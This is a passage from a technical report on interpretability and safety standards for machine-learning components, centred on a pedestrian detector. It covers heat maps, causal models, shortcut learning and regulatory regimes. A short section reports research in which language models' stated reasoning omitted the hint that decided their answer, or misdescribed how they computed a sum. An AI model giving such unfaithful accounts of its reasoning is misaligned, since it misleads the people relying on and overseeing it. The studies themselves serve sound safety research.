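Grad-CAM takes the activity in one of the network's last layers, weights each part by how strongly the score responds to it, and projects the total back onto the image. The resulting heat map is more useful for explaining false detections than missed ones. Cima and colleagues point out that an enlarged picture of an aircraft is clear proof of a correct detection, but the absence of one is hard to justify.

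For a missed pedestrian, a counterfactual explanation may be more useful. It is the smallest plausible change to the input that would have reversed the output. If shortening the poncho to the knee raised the score from 0.31 to 0.52, a developer would suspect that the detector depends on visible legs.

Concept-based methods test whether a concept that people already have in mind affects a network's output. In TCAV, a method from Google, engineers collect pictures with and without the concept, find the direction in the network's internal values that separates the two sets, and measure whether moving in that direction raises the network's score for a given class.

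Mechanistic methods aim to describe the computation inside a network. Chris Olah and colleagues showed in 2020 how an image network builds a car detector from units that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. The detector is tuned to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. An engineer could check such a description against common sense, but each one covers only a tiny part of a network.

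Engineers can use a structural causal model to calculate what would happen if they changed a variable. Suppose a detector misses 4 per cent of pedestrians when the wipers are off and 12 per cent when they are on. Rain causes both the wiper use and the extra misses, so switching the wipers on in dry weather would leave the miss rate at 4 per cent. An attribution method applied to these records could rank wiper use as an important factor. A causal model with arrows from rain to wiper use and to misses would correctly predict the 4 per cent rate, provided the records included rain.

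### Shortcuts in chest X-ray models

The best evidence for attribution methods comes from medicine. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams published networks that seemed to detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained similar networks, which lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from other hospitals.

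A network could easily succeed on the training data just by recognising the source of an image. All 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, while all 112,120 negative ones came from a single American institution. Heat maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also marked image edges, arrows and the letters radiographers add to indicate the patient's left or right side.

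The heat maps suggested which features to test, and DeGrave and colleagues tested them by editing the images. When they swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the letters, by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. When they moved the collarbone region to the top of the image, where it appears in many positive images, the predicted odds rose. These experiments showed that the networks used these features.

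A test at another hospital would not always have exposed the problem. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If either is related to the disease in both places, a network that relies on it will pass the outside test for the wrong reason.

Engineers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they train the final model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each test for one kind of shortcut. These networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Such a test covers only the shortcuts its designers thought of, whereas a heat map can reveal one that nobody expected. *A Pipeline for Automated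 Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) notes that shortcut learning is not limited to particular network designs and that more data does not necessarily help.

Cima and colleagues describe a similar fault in an aircraft detector, which mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included a helicopter whose rotor sits on a cone-shaped part. The mistake is easy to understand after seeing the two pictures together, and the developers could then look for other cone-shaped objects.

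### Whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the output. A heat map can look convincing without being faithful. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested the faithfulness of heat maps by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones. A network with random weights recognises nothing, so faithful heat maps should change completely. In another test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the label given to each image.

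According to Cima and colleagues, Grad-CAM and a simple gradient method passed these tests, but guided backpropagation, also widely used, failed. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector. A map showing a pedestrian's outline looks like a good explanation of a pedestrian detector, even if the outline comes from the image and hardly depends on the model's weights.

Passing is only a minimum requirement. In 2019, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, published an example in which the heat maps for "husky" and "flute" marked much the same parts of a photograph of a dog. Both maps may correctly show where the network gets its information, but neither explains why the answer was a dog. Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2022 that several attribution methods were ineffective at finding a shortcut the user did not already know to look for, especially one that was hard to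 see, such as a slight blur. The letters on the X-rays were an easy case because anyone can see them.

A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation it performed. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a mechanistic method to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the approximate sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done this, it described carrying the one, as children learn at school. The tracing method gave the team satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

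Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint at the answer. In cases where the hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1. Both models are now old and neither is a driving system, but the results show that fluent reasoning can leave out the factor that decided the answer.

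### Whether explanations improve decisions

Even a faithful explanation helps an operator only if it leads to better decisions. In a 2023 study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Predictions from a good model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points with explanatory heat maps. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding heat maps that could have exposed the bias reduced the loss to 9.1 points, a difference that may be due to chance.

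In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found a related problem in an experiment where 308 people answered questions with the help of a language model. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

An explanation can increase trust without helping people recognise errors. EASA points out that an explanation that warns of a malfunction should not raise trust. Asking operators whether they find explanations helpful is therefore a poor test. Engineers have to measure how often operators accept wrong outputs with and without the explanation.

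### Matching methods to safety evidence

In *Output Type Before Quality* (2026), Priyadershi, Pitale and two fellow engineers at the chipmaker NVIDIA started from the safety standards. They asked what kind of evidence each stage of safety work requires, and whether a given method can produce it. They noted, for instance, that ISO/PAS 8800 describes a chain of cause and effect from a triggering condition to an error, which can then spread through the system. SHAP, the most common method in a review of 84 papers on automated driving, returns a ranked list, which doesn't show causal links however good the ranking is.

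They drew 19 criteria from AMLAS, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262, and sorted them into seven stages from hazard identification to incident investigation. One criterion asks for a directed path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour. They then judged whether the output of each of six types of method satisfies each criterion, partly satisfies it or fails:

| Method | Satisfied | Partly satisfied | Failed |
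|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Reasoning trace | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

The ratings rest on a hierarchy of questions proposed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Questions about association ask what tends to occur together, such as wipers being on and pedestrians being missed. Questions about intervention ask what would happen if somebody changed a variable. Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Priyadershi and colleagues place SHAP, Grad-CAM and reasoning traces on the level of association, and methods on that level cannot answer questions about intervention, however well they are engineered.

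To compare methods at each stage, they gave two points for a satisfied criterion and one for a partly satisfied one:

lead = (best score of a causal method − best score of any other method) ÷ highest possible score

Hazard identification has four criteria, so the highest possible score is 8. The structural causal model scored 8 and the next best method, the counterfactual explanation, scored 3, a lead of (8 − 3) ÷ 8 = 62.5 per cent. The lead was 50 per cent in both incident investigation and data management. Priyadershi and colleagues call causal methods necessary where the lead is at least 30 per cent, and only these three stages meet that threshold. At the other four stages, another method scored at least as high.

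The result holds if any single rating moves by one step, but it is close for data management. One such change would cut its lead to 33 per cent, and a second could cut it to 17 per cent. Priyadershi and colleagues did all the rating themselves and plan to repeat it with outside raters.

A more basic objection is that the study reads "cause and effect" in the standards in Pearl's technical sense, and it acknowledges that other readings would favour causal methods less. An engineer can also draw a causal chain by hand, as safety engineers have done for decades, and support each link with an experiment. DeGrave and colleagues did something similar when they swapped the letters on X-rays. The study therefore makes a good case that hazard analysis needs causal evidence, but a weaker one that this evidence must come from a fitted causal model.

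### The test on 1,996 driving clips

The ratings concern only the type of output, so a causal model with many wrong arrows would still get full marks. Priyadershi and colleagues also tried three of the methods on data from an NVIDIA vision-language-action model, which turns camera images into a planned path and a short text. They disturbed 1,996 real driving clips with brightness changes, darkness, noise, fog, motion blur, rain and blocked sensors. Varying the severity gave 40 versions of each clip, or 79,840 in total.

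The fitted causal model linked only brightness, darkness and noise to changes in the planned path. It left out the other four disturbances, although a simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips showed that all seven had an effect. A less strict statistical threshold added fog to the model, but motion blur, rain and blocked sensors were still missing. Priyadershi and colleagues attribute these omissions to the statistical test, which was too weak to detect smaller effects in sparse data.

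The simple comparison is a controlled experiment, because the team added the disturbances themselves and compared versions of the same clips. It therefore supports a causal conclusion about each disturbance as simulated, although the team describes it only as correlational evidence that can serve for screening. It does not show the steps through which the disturbance changed the path, which a good causal graph would add.

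The team applied SHAP to a statistical model that predicts how far the planned path will deviate, but that model accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation. In one clip, a change in brightness moved the planned path by 32 metres as the car approached a stop signal at low speed, but SHAP ranked brightness eighth. In 53 per cent of comparable cases, it placed the true disturbance among its top five.

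An attempt to infer the cause of a failure from its later effects was right in 30.4 per cent of cases, while always naming the most common cause would have been right in 30.8 per cent. Incident investigators need this kind of diagnosis, and it is one of the stages where the ratings most favour causal methods. The test covered only one driving model and one dataset.

### Reasoning traces as evidence

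The driving model produces a reasoning trace during the drive, a text with fields for an action, its target and a reason. People can read it without training. Priyadershi and colleagues gave reasoning traces and causal models 4 out of 6 points each for run-time monitoring.

They then looked at the 19,461 disturbed versions in which the planned path deviated most, by more than about 15 metres. At least one field of the trace changed in 48.4 per cent of them. In the rest, the text stayed the same even though the car planned a very different path. Two of the four engineers had reported a correlation of 0.99 between the consistency of traces and the safety of the path, but that correlation does not make the trace reliable in any particular case.

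A monitor would also have less information than the researchers, who could compare the trace from a foggy clip with the trace from the same clip without fog. A car on a foggy road has only the foggy images. The traces also use a fixed vocabulary, so they cannot include a cause that the developers left out of it.

A trace is still useful if engineers treat it as another output to check. If the trace reads "stop for pedestrian" but the planned path continues at full speed, the contradiction is a reason for the vehicle to slow down. Investigators can use a trace as a lead, but they should confirm the stated reason, for example by removing the pedestrian from the recorded images and running the model again.

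### Whether to require interpretability at all

Rudin argues that developers of high-stakes systems should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. A simplified explanation must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. One of her examples is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts have used.

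This argument is hard to answer when the inputs are a few meaningful quantities, as in an uncertainty wrapper's decision tree or SMIRK's braking rule. It is weaker for camera images, where a single pixel means nothing. Cima and colleagues set interpretable designs aside because they assume that simple, transparent models could not perform well enough for their applications. Rudin's group has developed networks that compare an image with learned examples, but Cima and colleagues note that a person still cannot work through these by hand. Developers of a pedestrian detector should therefore keep everything around the network interpretable, but may have to accept that the network itself is not.

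Others would rely on thorough validation. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribe some drugs because trials show they work, although nobody fully understands how. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods cannot justify a model's decision about an individual patient, and recommended rigorous testing instead. Cima and colleagues go further. They regard well-documented data, a controlled training process and statistical guarantees as an explanation of the whole system, and consider this explanation stronger than any available for complex human decisions.

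Safety evidence should come mainly from validation, because it measures how often the detector fails. But the X-ray networks show that test data can fail to represent the conditions of use without anybody noticing. Cima and colleagues accept this and see explanations as a way to detect that a model is using its data in unintended ways.

The evidence best supports the view that interpretability is a means of meeting other requirements. The heat maps became useful when researchers confirmed the suspected fault in the X-ray networks, because developers could then correct the fault with better data. The maps themselves did not make the networks safer. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) similarly writes that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. One risk of this view is that a team under time pressure will drop interpretability work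 because it is only a means. A project can prevent this by requiring a search for shortcuts before release, with a written record of what the team looked for and found.

### Making "shall be explainable" testable

A testable requirement names the user, the decision, the form of the explanation and a way to find out whether it is right. The values in this table are illustrative:

| User and decision | What the user gets | Test | Limit |
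|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: whether to change the training data | A list of features outside the pedestrian that affect the score | Train 14 detectors, each with a different planted shortcut, and have a team that does not know the shortcuts look for them | The team finds all 14 |
| Assessor: whether to accept that the detector relies on the person | Heat maps for 1,000 correct detections of different people | Replace the unmarked background, then separately cover the marked pixels | The score stays above the threshold in 95% of cases with a new background, and falls below it in 95% with the marked pixels covered |
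| Remote operator: whether to approve a driverless car's route past a closure | A camera picture and one sentence, within 2 seconds | Operators judge 200 routes, 50 of them wrong, and half of the operators get no explanation | With the explanation, operators approve at least a third fewer wrong routes and no fewer correct ones |
| Investigator: which part failed first | A recording of all inputs, scores and commands for the last 30 seconds | Stage 20 failures in a simulator and give two investigators the recordings separately | Both identify the cause in at least 18 |

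If the team finds all 14 planted shortcuts, the formula for tests without a miss gives 95 per cent confidence that it would find more than 80 per cent of similar ones. Some of the shortcuts should be hard to see, such as a slight blur, because attribution methods tend to miss these. The team should also examine a few detectors without a planted shortcut, to show how often it reports a fault that does not exist.

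Before using heat maps, the assessor should require that they change when the model's weights are randomised and when the labels are shuffled, two of the checks that Cima and colleagues derive from Adebayo's work. Cima and colleagues also require that the method not use the correct answer. A heat map drawn around the labelled box would always mark the pedestrian, even when the detector had relied on the kerb.

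The background test measures the detector's response directly, so it does not depend on a heat map being faithful. However, an edited image may look unnatural, and this alone could change the score. Engineers can estimate this effect by cutting out the pedestrian and pasting the same person back into the original background, which should leave the score almost unchanged.

The table contains no requirement for the driver of a car with emergency braking, who needs a warning sound and working brakes in the last seconds before a collision.

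## What current standards and laws ask for

The sample requirements for SMIRK's detector range from a limit on missed pedestrians to a search for planted shortcuts, but no standard or law sets their thresholds. Most current documents cover robustness and explainability. Few treat predictive uncertainty as a separate property, and nearly all leave developers to choose the thresholds.

A law binds everyone within its scope, but a standard is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer's contract requires it. ISO and IEC also publish documents that rank below a full International Standard. Technical reports contain only information, while technical specifications and publicly available specifications (PAS) can contain requirements but need less agreement among national standards bodies than a full standard does.

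### Cars: ISO/PAS 8800

The main document for learned components in cars is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions, such as corrupted memory, and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies, such as a detector's inability to recognise people in ponchos. Hazard analysis stays with these two older car standards, so a project starts from safety requirements that the vehicle team has already assigned to the AI system.

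Clause 9 describes how to turn these into more detailed requirements. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, restates what the clause demands. Applied to SMIRK, the work would look like this:

1. Define the input space. One part describes the world, such as roads, weather and people. The other describes the data, such as colour images of 752 by 480 pixels.
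2. Refine the vehicle team's requirements into requirements on the AI system.
3. Trace each refined requirement to one of the original requirements, an assumption or a critical scenario, or else to a possible cause of failure.
4. Justify why the refined requirements are enough to meet the original ones, or to prevent or mitigate the insufficiencies.
5. Report to the vehicle team any requirement that the detector fails, or meets in only part of the input space.
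6. Add requirements that support safety in operation, such as recording objects that the radar confirms but the detector rejects.

After the poncho accident, the team would trace the miss to a cause, such as training images in which everyone's legs are visible. The team could then require the detector to meet the same miss rate for people whose clothes hide their legs. Hawkins also lists a duty to link dataset requirements to the safety requirements, so the team would specify how many such people the images must show. An assessor could then trace a safety requirement to the data meant to train the detector to meet it, though still not to particular weights.

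Part of clause 9 deals with refining requirements to manage uncertainty. Ways to do this include attaching a probability to each output, narrowing the input space and adding a sensor. Hawkins applies the document to the stop-sign detector from the AMLAS example. His requirements on the model cover performance and robustness, but not predictive uncertainty or interpretability. The only related safeguard is a filter in front of the detector that can reject images that are too dark or noisy. A rejection could then trigger a safe response.

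The safety-related properties in ISO/PAS 8800 are a subset of the general AI properties in the AI terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989. That standard defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which no test can demonstrate. It defines explainability as expressing the important factors behind a result in a way people can understand. It has no entry for predictive uncertainty, and the closest term is predictability, which means that people can make reliable assumptions about the output. The two differ, because a detector that always misses people in ponchos is predictable to an engineer who knows about the weakness, even if it reports high confidence in each wrong output.

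### No route from an integrity level to a test

ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify how much evidence a detector needs at each ASIL. No tables like the method tables in ISO 26262 set the number of test encounters or the size of a disturbance, although researchers have proposed ways to link tests to ASILs. ISO explains that applications differ too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each project therefore has to build its own assurance argument.

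The project still needs thresholds. According to Hawkins, every test case for an AI component must have pass/fail criteria. His figures come from the stop-sign example, not from the standard. A supplier who copied them would have to show that they suit its vehicle.

His example also shows how much is left to judgement. The detector is for British roads, but the team trained it on about 52,000 German images. They removed signs that do not exist in Britain, merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and generated artificial rain. Hawkins wants evidence that the detector handles fog at least as well as a competent human driver. In tests, it kept its required score up to a haze setting of 0.5, but the comparison would also require testing people at that setting. Two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether such evidence is sufficient.

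### What will replace ISO/PAS 8800

ISO marked the document for revision on 10 February 2026. ISO first considered splitting it into further publicly available specifications, including *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, which it abandoned on 16 March. On 7 October it registered two projects for full International Standards instead. Part 1 of *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* will define terms and concepts, and Part 2 will contain general requirements and the AI safety life cycle.

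Part 2 is unlikely to give the developers of a pedestrian detector much more detail, because its requirements are meant to apply to every AI technology and every use in a car. Later parts are meant to refine them for methods such as machine learning. Two technical reports, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, may help sooner. DIN lists both as ISO projects that began in June 2026. Technical reports can explain metrics but cannot require anyone to reach a particular value.

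CRI's *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026) reports that Chinese and American experts will jointly head a China-led project to write an international standard for AI safety in cars, with participants from countries including Germany, France and Japan. The planned standard covers the poor interpretability and inherent uncertainty of large AI models, as well as diagnosis and redundancy. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, said its main goal was to establish quantitative indicators. He gave a failure rate of at most one incident per 10,000 operating hours as a key figure for automated driving. Engineers would then divide that rate among AI subsystems and scenarios.

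One incident in 10,000 hours is a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, ten times the highest rate in the SIL 1 band. The two are not directly comparable, because an incident need not be a dangerous failure. Dividing the allowed rate among components also requires knowing how often each component is needed. Suppose, for illustration, that the pedestrian detector is allowed a quarter of the incidents, or one failure in 40,000 hours. If someone steps into the car's path once every 20 hours, the detector may miss one in 2,000 encounters. On quiet roads with one encounter every 200 hours, it may miss one in 200, which is ten times the miss rate under the same hourly limit.

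### Rules for the whole vehicle

Binding rules for cars mostly apply to the vehicle, not the model inside it. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the regulation in June 2026. China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan developed it together. A global technical regulation affects manufacturers only once countries put it into national law.

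People's Daily Online's *水平不能低于“老司机”？* (2026; roughly, "No worse than an experienced driver?") presents the regulation as a worldwide answer to what counts as safe automated driving. As with the careful and competent driver in AMLAS, developers of a detector have no threshold to work to until somebody measures such a driver's performance.

In August, China's industry ministry announced a mandatory national standard on the safety of automated driving systems, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Xinhua had reported in June that China's national standards would add more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. A Level 3 car drives itself but may need the driver to take over, while a Level 4 car needs no driver within its operational design domain (ODD). SMIRK only assists a driver, so it is at neither level.

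Vehicle-level rules already set numerical requirements for emergency braking. In 2024 the US regulator NHTSA adopted FMVSS 127, which requires new light vehicles to brake automatically for pedestrians. In defined track tests, by day and in darkness, the car must stop without touching a test dummy. The rule also covers ghost braking, so the car must not brake hard in tests where it drives over a steel plate or between two parked cars. These requirements apply whether the software is learned or programmed. But the tests use standard dummies, so a car could pass every test and still fail to detect a person in a poncho.

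### Industry: technology classes and usage levels

For other industries, the starting point is TR 5469, the technical report from ISO/IEC that lists five problems in verifying learned components. It sorts AI along two axes. The first is the usage level, which describes what the AI does in relation to a safety function. The examples in this table are illustrative:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a car |
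|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works within a safety-related system and can make automated decisions | The pedestrian detector that triggers braking |
| A2 | Works within a safety-related system but makes no automated decisions | A learned diagnostic that reports a dirty camera |
| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that writes code for the braking function |
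| B2 | Helps only in development, for a function that does not decide automatically | A tool that writes code for a fault display |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A route planner that avoids busy streets, so the car needs emergency braking less often |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A voice assistant on a separate computer |

The second axis is the technology class, which describes how far engineers can rely on established methods:

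- **Class I:** they can develop and review the AI with existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary properties.
- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and engineers cannot identify such methods.

A learned formula that predicts braking distance from speed and grip could be in Class I, because the physics is known and an engineer can check the formula. SMIRK's detector is not in Class I, and whether it belongs in Class II or III depends on whether robustness tests, run-time monitors and similar methods are good enough for the hazard. An assessor needs to answer that question most, and the classification only records the answer. ISO/PAS 8800 does not use the classes explicitly, although it treats ISO 26262 alone as sufficient for some AI technology.

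For AI that cannot comply with existing standards directly, an ISO/IEC report proposes a three-stage principle. Engineers look separately at how they acquire the data, how the model learns from the data, and how it produces outputs in use. For each stage, they choose the relevant properties and derive acceptance criteria. Because they choose the properties case by case, robustness, uncertainty handling and interpretability are not fixed requirements. The report has separate headings for transparency and explainability, changing environments, and malicious inputs, but none for predictive uncertainty.

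TR 5469 is a technical report, so suppliers cannot conform to it as they can to IEC 61508. Its successor, the TS 22440 series (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*), is meant to change this. ISO/IEC describes Part 1 as providing requirements on properties, methods and architectures, for use with the applicable functional safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance. Part 3 will contain examples, and voting on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group from the AI and functional safety committees is writing the series. This matters because terms such as "validation" mean different things in the two fields. ML developers validate a model by comparing candidates on data kept out of training, whereas safety engineers validate a system by confirming that it is safe in its intended use.

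### Aviation: learning assurance

EASA, the European aviation regulator, covers all three properties in more detail than the other regimes. Its 2024 concept paper replaces the V-model with a W-shaped process called learning assurance. In the first half, developers specify the data, train the model and verify it. In the second, they convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because the conversion can change its outputs, for example by rounding the weights. They then check the result against the original requirements.

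EASA uses "stability" for small changes to the input and "robustness" for adverse conditions, and expects evidence of both. It also asks developers to quantify how much worse the model could perform on new data. For a large network, developers will mainly have to use a held-out test set, because textbook generalization bounds are too loose.

To handle predictive uncertainty, the system should be able to monitor whether its inputs are within the operational design domain (ODD) and whether its confidence in its outputs is high enough. For interpretability, EASA distinguishes between what engineers and investigators need and what pilots need.

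The paper sets no general accuracy threshold, but it limits where developers can use learned components. EASA initially accepts none at DAL A or B, the levels for functions whose failure would be catastrophic or hazardous. With conventional software, developers can sometimes assign an item a lower level because another item backs it up, but they cannot do this with a learned item to avoid the limit. A learned component that warns about taxiway signs could qualify at a lower level, while a learned flight control could not. EASA intends to revise the restriction as it gains experience.

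This restriction is cruder than a performance threshold because it excludes very reliable learned components along with poor ones. It is easier to enforce, though, because an assessor can apply it using only the safety assessment, without an agreed measure of robustness.

EASA also accepts that developers may not be able to understand a model's inner workings well enough. They must then assess the residual risk and, if necessary, reduce it by other means, such as a monitor or a conventional backup. This allowance is realistic, but it makes safety depend on the monitor or backup working in situations where the model fails.

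EASA has begun to turn this guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published notice of proposed amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications and acceptable means of compliance for trustworthy AI, and was open for consultation until February 2026. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the framework to each area of aviation. An NPA is not binding until EASA adopts a final text. The next version of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 of June 2026, is not binding either.

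Industry is writing a matching process standard, ED-324, which its American co-developer SAE calls ARP6983. The draft covers models that, like SMIRK's detector, learn from labelled data before release and do not change in use. If regulators recognise the standard as a way to show compliance, applicants could eventually use it for learned components as they use DO-178C for conventional aircraft software. Until then, they have to agree with the regulator on what evidence to provide for each project, as Collins Aerospace did with the FAA for its altitude function.

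### Medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves or clears medical devices before sale. Its guidance on AI is not binding, but a manufacturer who departs from it has to convince the agency by other means. Draft guidance from January 2025 covers the whole life of an AI-enabled device. It recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals and by patient group, monitoring the device for changes in the data, and explaining its inputs, outputs and limits to users. The confidence intervals describe the test results, so they do not show how far to trust the output for one patient.

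Under guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can also seek authorisation for retraining in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests for each one and the acceptance criteria. If the agency authorises it, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A similar plan for SMIRK could allow retraining with images of people in ponchos, provided the new detector also passed every earlier test. The manufacturer would propose the thresholds in the plan.

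### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a law, and it sets duties for high-risk AI systems. Three of its articles relate to the properties:

- **Article 13** requires enough transparency for the organisation using a system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, its robustness and the circumstances that could affect them.
- **Article 14** requires human oversight. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, and stop it.
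- **Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and developers can achieve this through backups or fail-safe plans.

None of these articles requires a system to attach an uncertainty estimate to its outputs, though an estimate could help people interpret those outputs. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the developer has defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose, but the Act does not set values for accuracy or robustness.

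Most of these duties do not apply directly to a pedestrian detector in a car. Cars and aircraft already need approval under their own laws, and a second approval under the AI Act could duplicate or contradict the first. Article 2 therefore exempts AI in these products from most of the Act. When the EU makes new rules under the sector laws, it has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. EASA, for example, wrote NPA 2025-07 partly to bring those requirements into aviation. The Act affects SMIRK's detector only through future vehicle rules, which could be stricter or more lenient than Articles 13 to 15.

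For systems the Act covers directly, European standards are supposed to supply the detail. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing them at the European Commission's request. The first part of one draft, prEN 18229, covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and the second part covers accuracy and robustness. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a developer who follows it can presume their system meets the corresponding duties.

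The EU postponed the duties partly because the standards were not ready for the original deadline of August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an article in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including safety components in road traffic management, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Whether standards should set numbers

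Without common numerical limits, two carmakers can both follow ISO/PAS 8800 and sell very different detectors. Suppose one tolerates one missed pedestrian in 5,000 encounters and the other tolerates one in 500. Both can trace their requirement to a hazard, justify it and pass their own tests. A buyer cannot tell the two cars apart, and the stricter company bears higher costs. An assessor who finds the second figure too lenient has no published limit to cite. Numerical targets are normal elsewhere in functional safety. The pressure-vessel valve, for example, has to cut the risk by a factor of 150. Li's project is a response to the lack of common limits, and CRI also criticises current international standards for offering only general principles.

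The main objection to setting a limit in a standard is that a suitable limit for a model depends on the system around it. A detector that misses a pedestrian in 10 per cent of frames is adequate if the software needs 6 detections in 12 frames and the errors are independent. The same detector would miss one pedestrian in ten in a system that decides on a single frame. A standard that set the same limit for both systems would either impose unnecessary work on the first or be dangerous for the second.

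A numerical threshold also means little without the test data behind it, since developers could meet it by testing only on clear days. And a fixed threshold can become outdated. If detectors improve, a threshold that was demanding one year may give manufacturers a reason to stop improving their systems the next.

Very strict limits are impractical to verify by driving. If failures occur at a constant rate, engineers need about 3 ÷ r hours without a failure to verify a limit of r failures per hour, by the 3 ÷ p rule for tests without a miss. Li's figure would require 30,000 hours, or 125 days for ten cars driving around the clock. A limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, as in the lane-keeping example, would require 300 million hours, or about 34 years for a thousand cars driving around the clock. Any change to the model during that time could invalidate the result.

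These objections apply more to limits on a model's metrics than to limits on what the vehicle does. FMVSS 127 can require a car to stop for a dummy because a collision means the same thing whatever the car's design. Its weakness is limited coverage, which a regulator can improve with more varied dummies and unannounced tests. A vehicle test also lets the developer choose a better detector, a second sensor or a lower speed.

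Standards could also set numbers for the quality of evidence, which depend much less on the design. They could require 95 per cent confidence, require testers to count encounters instead of frames, and set a minimum number of encounters for each condition in the ODD. The illustrative carmakers would still choose their own miss rates, but they would have to prove them in the same way and could publish comparable results. For interpretability, a standard could set how many planted shortcuts a team has to find, although that number can't be derived from an accident rate. For now, standards would do better to limit vehicle behaviour and set requirements for evidence, and let each project derive its model's thresholds from those limits and requirements.

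### The regimes compared

The table leaves out the rules for whole vehicles, which do not address the three properties of a model separately.

| Regime | Force and status | Robustness | Predictive uncertainty | Interpretability | Thresholds for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 (cars) | Voluntary; ISO is preparing full standards to follow it | Requirements over the defined input space | Requirements refined to manage uncertainty in general | Can support the assurance argument | The project sets pass/fail criteria |
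| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (industry) | Informative; TS 22440 is to add requirements | Robust training and tests, chosen case by case | No separate heading among the properties | Transparency and explainability as a risk factor | None; engineers derive acceptance criteria |
| EASA concept paper (aviation) | Guidance; NPA 2025-07 proposes rules | Stability under small changes, and robustness in adverse conditions | Monitoring of the ODD and of output confidence | Separate objectives for engineers and for operators | None, but no learned items at DAL A or B at first |
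| FDA guidance (medical devices) | Non-binding; partly in draft in January 2025 | Results for patient groups, and monitoring for changed data | Confidence intervals for test results | Information for users on inputs, outputs and limits | The manufacturer proposes acceptance criteria |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 | Law; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028; cars and aircraft fall under sector law | An appropriate level, with resilience to errors and faults | No explicit duty | Users must be able to interpret the output | The developer defines them before testing, under Article 9 |

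## Combining the evidence into a safety argument

Current standards leave most thresholds to the developer, so an assessor of SMIRK has to judge the project's own case that the detector is safe enough. An assurance argument sets out that case by breaking a claim about safety into smaller claims until evidence, such as a test report, can support each one, and by stating the assumptions behind them. Paterson and colleagues point out that such an argument holds only in its stated context. For example, evidence that the detector works on a clear country road at noon does not show that it works in a city at dusk.

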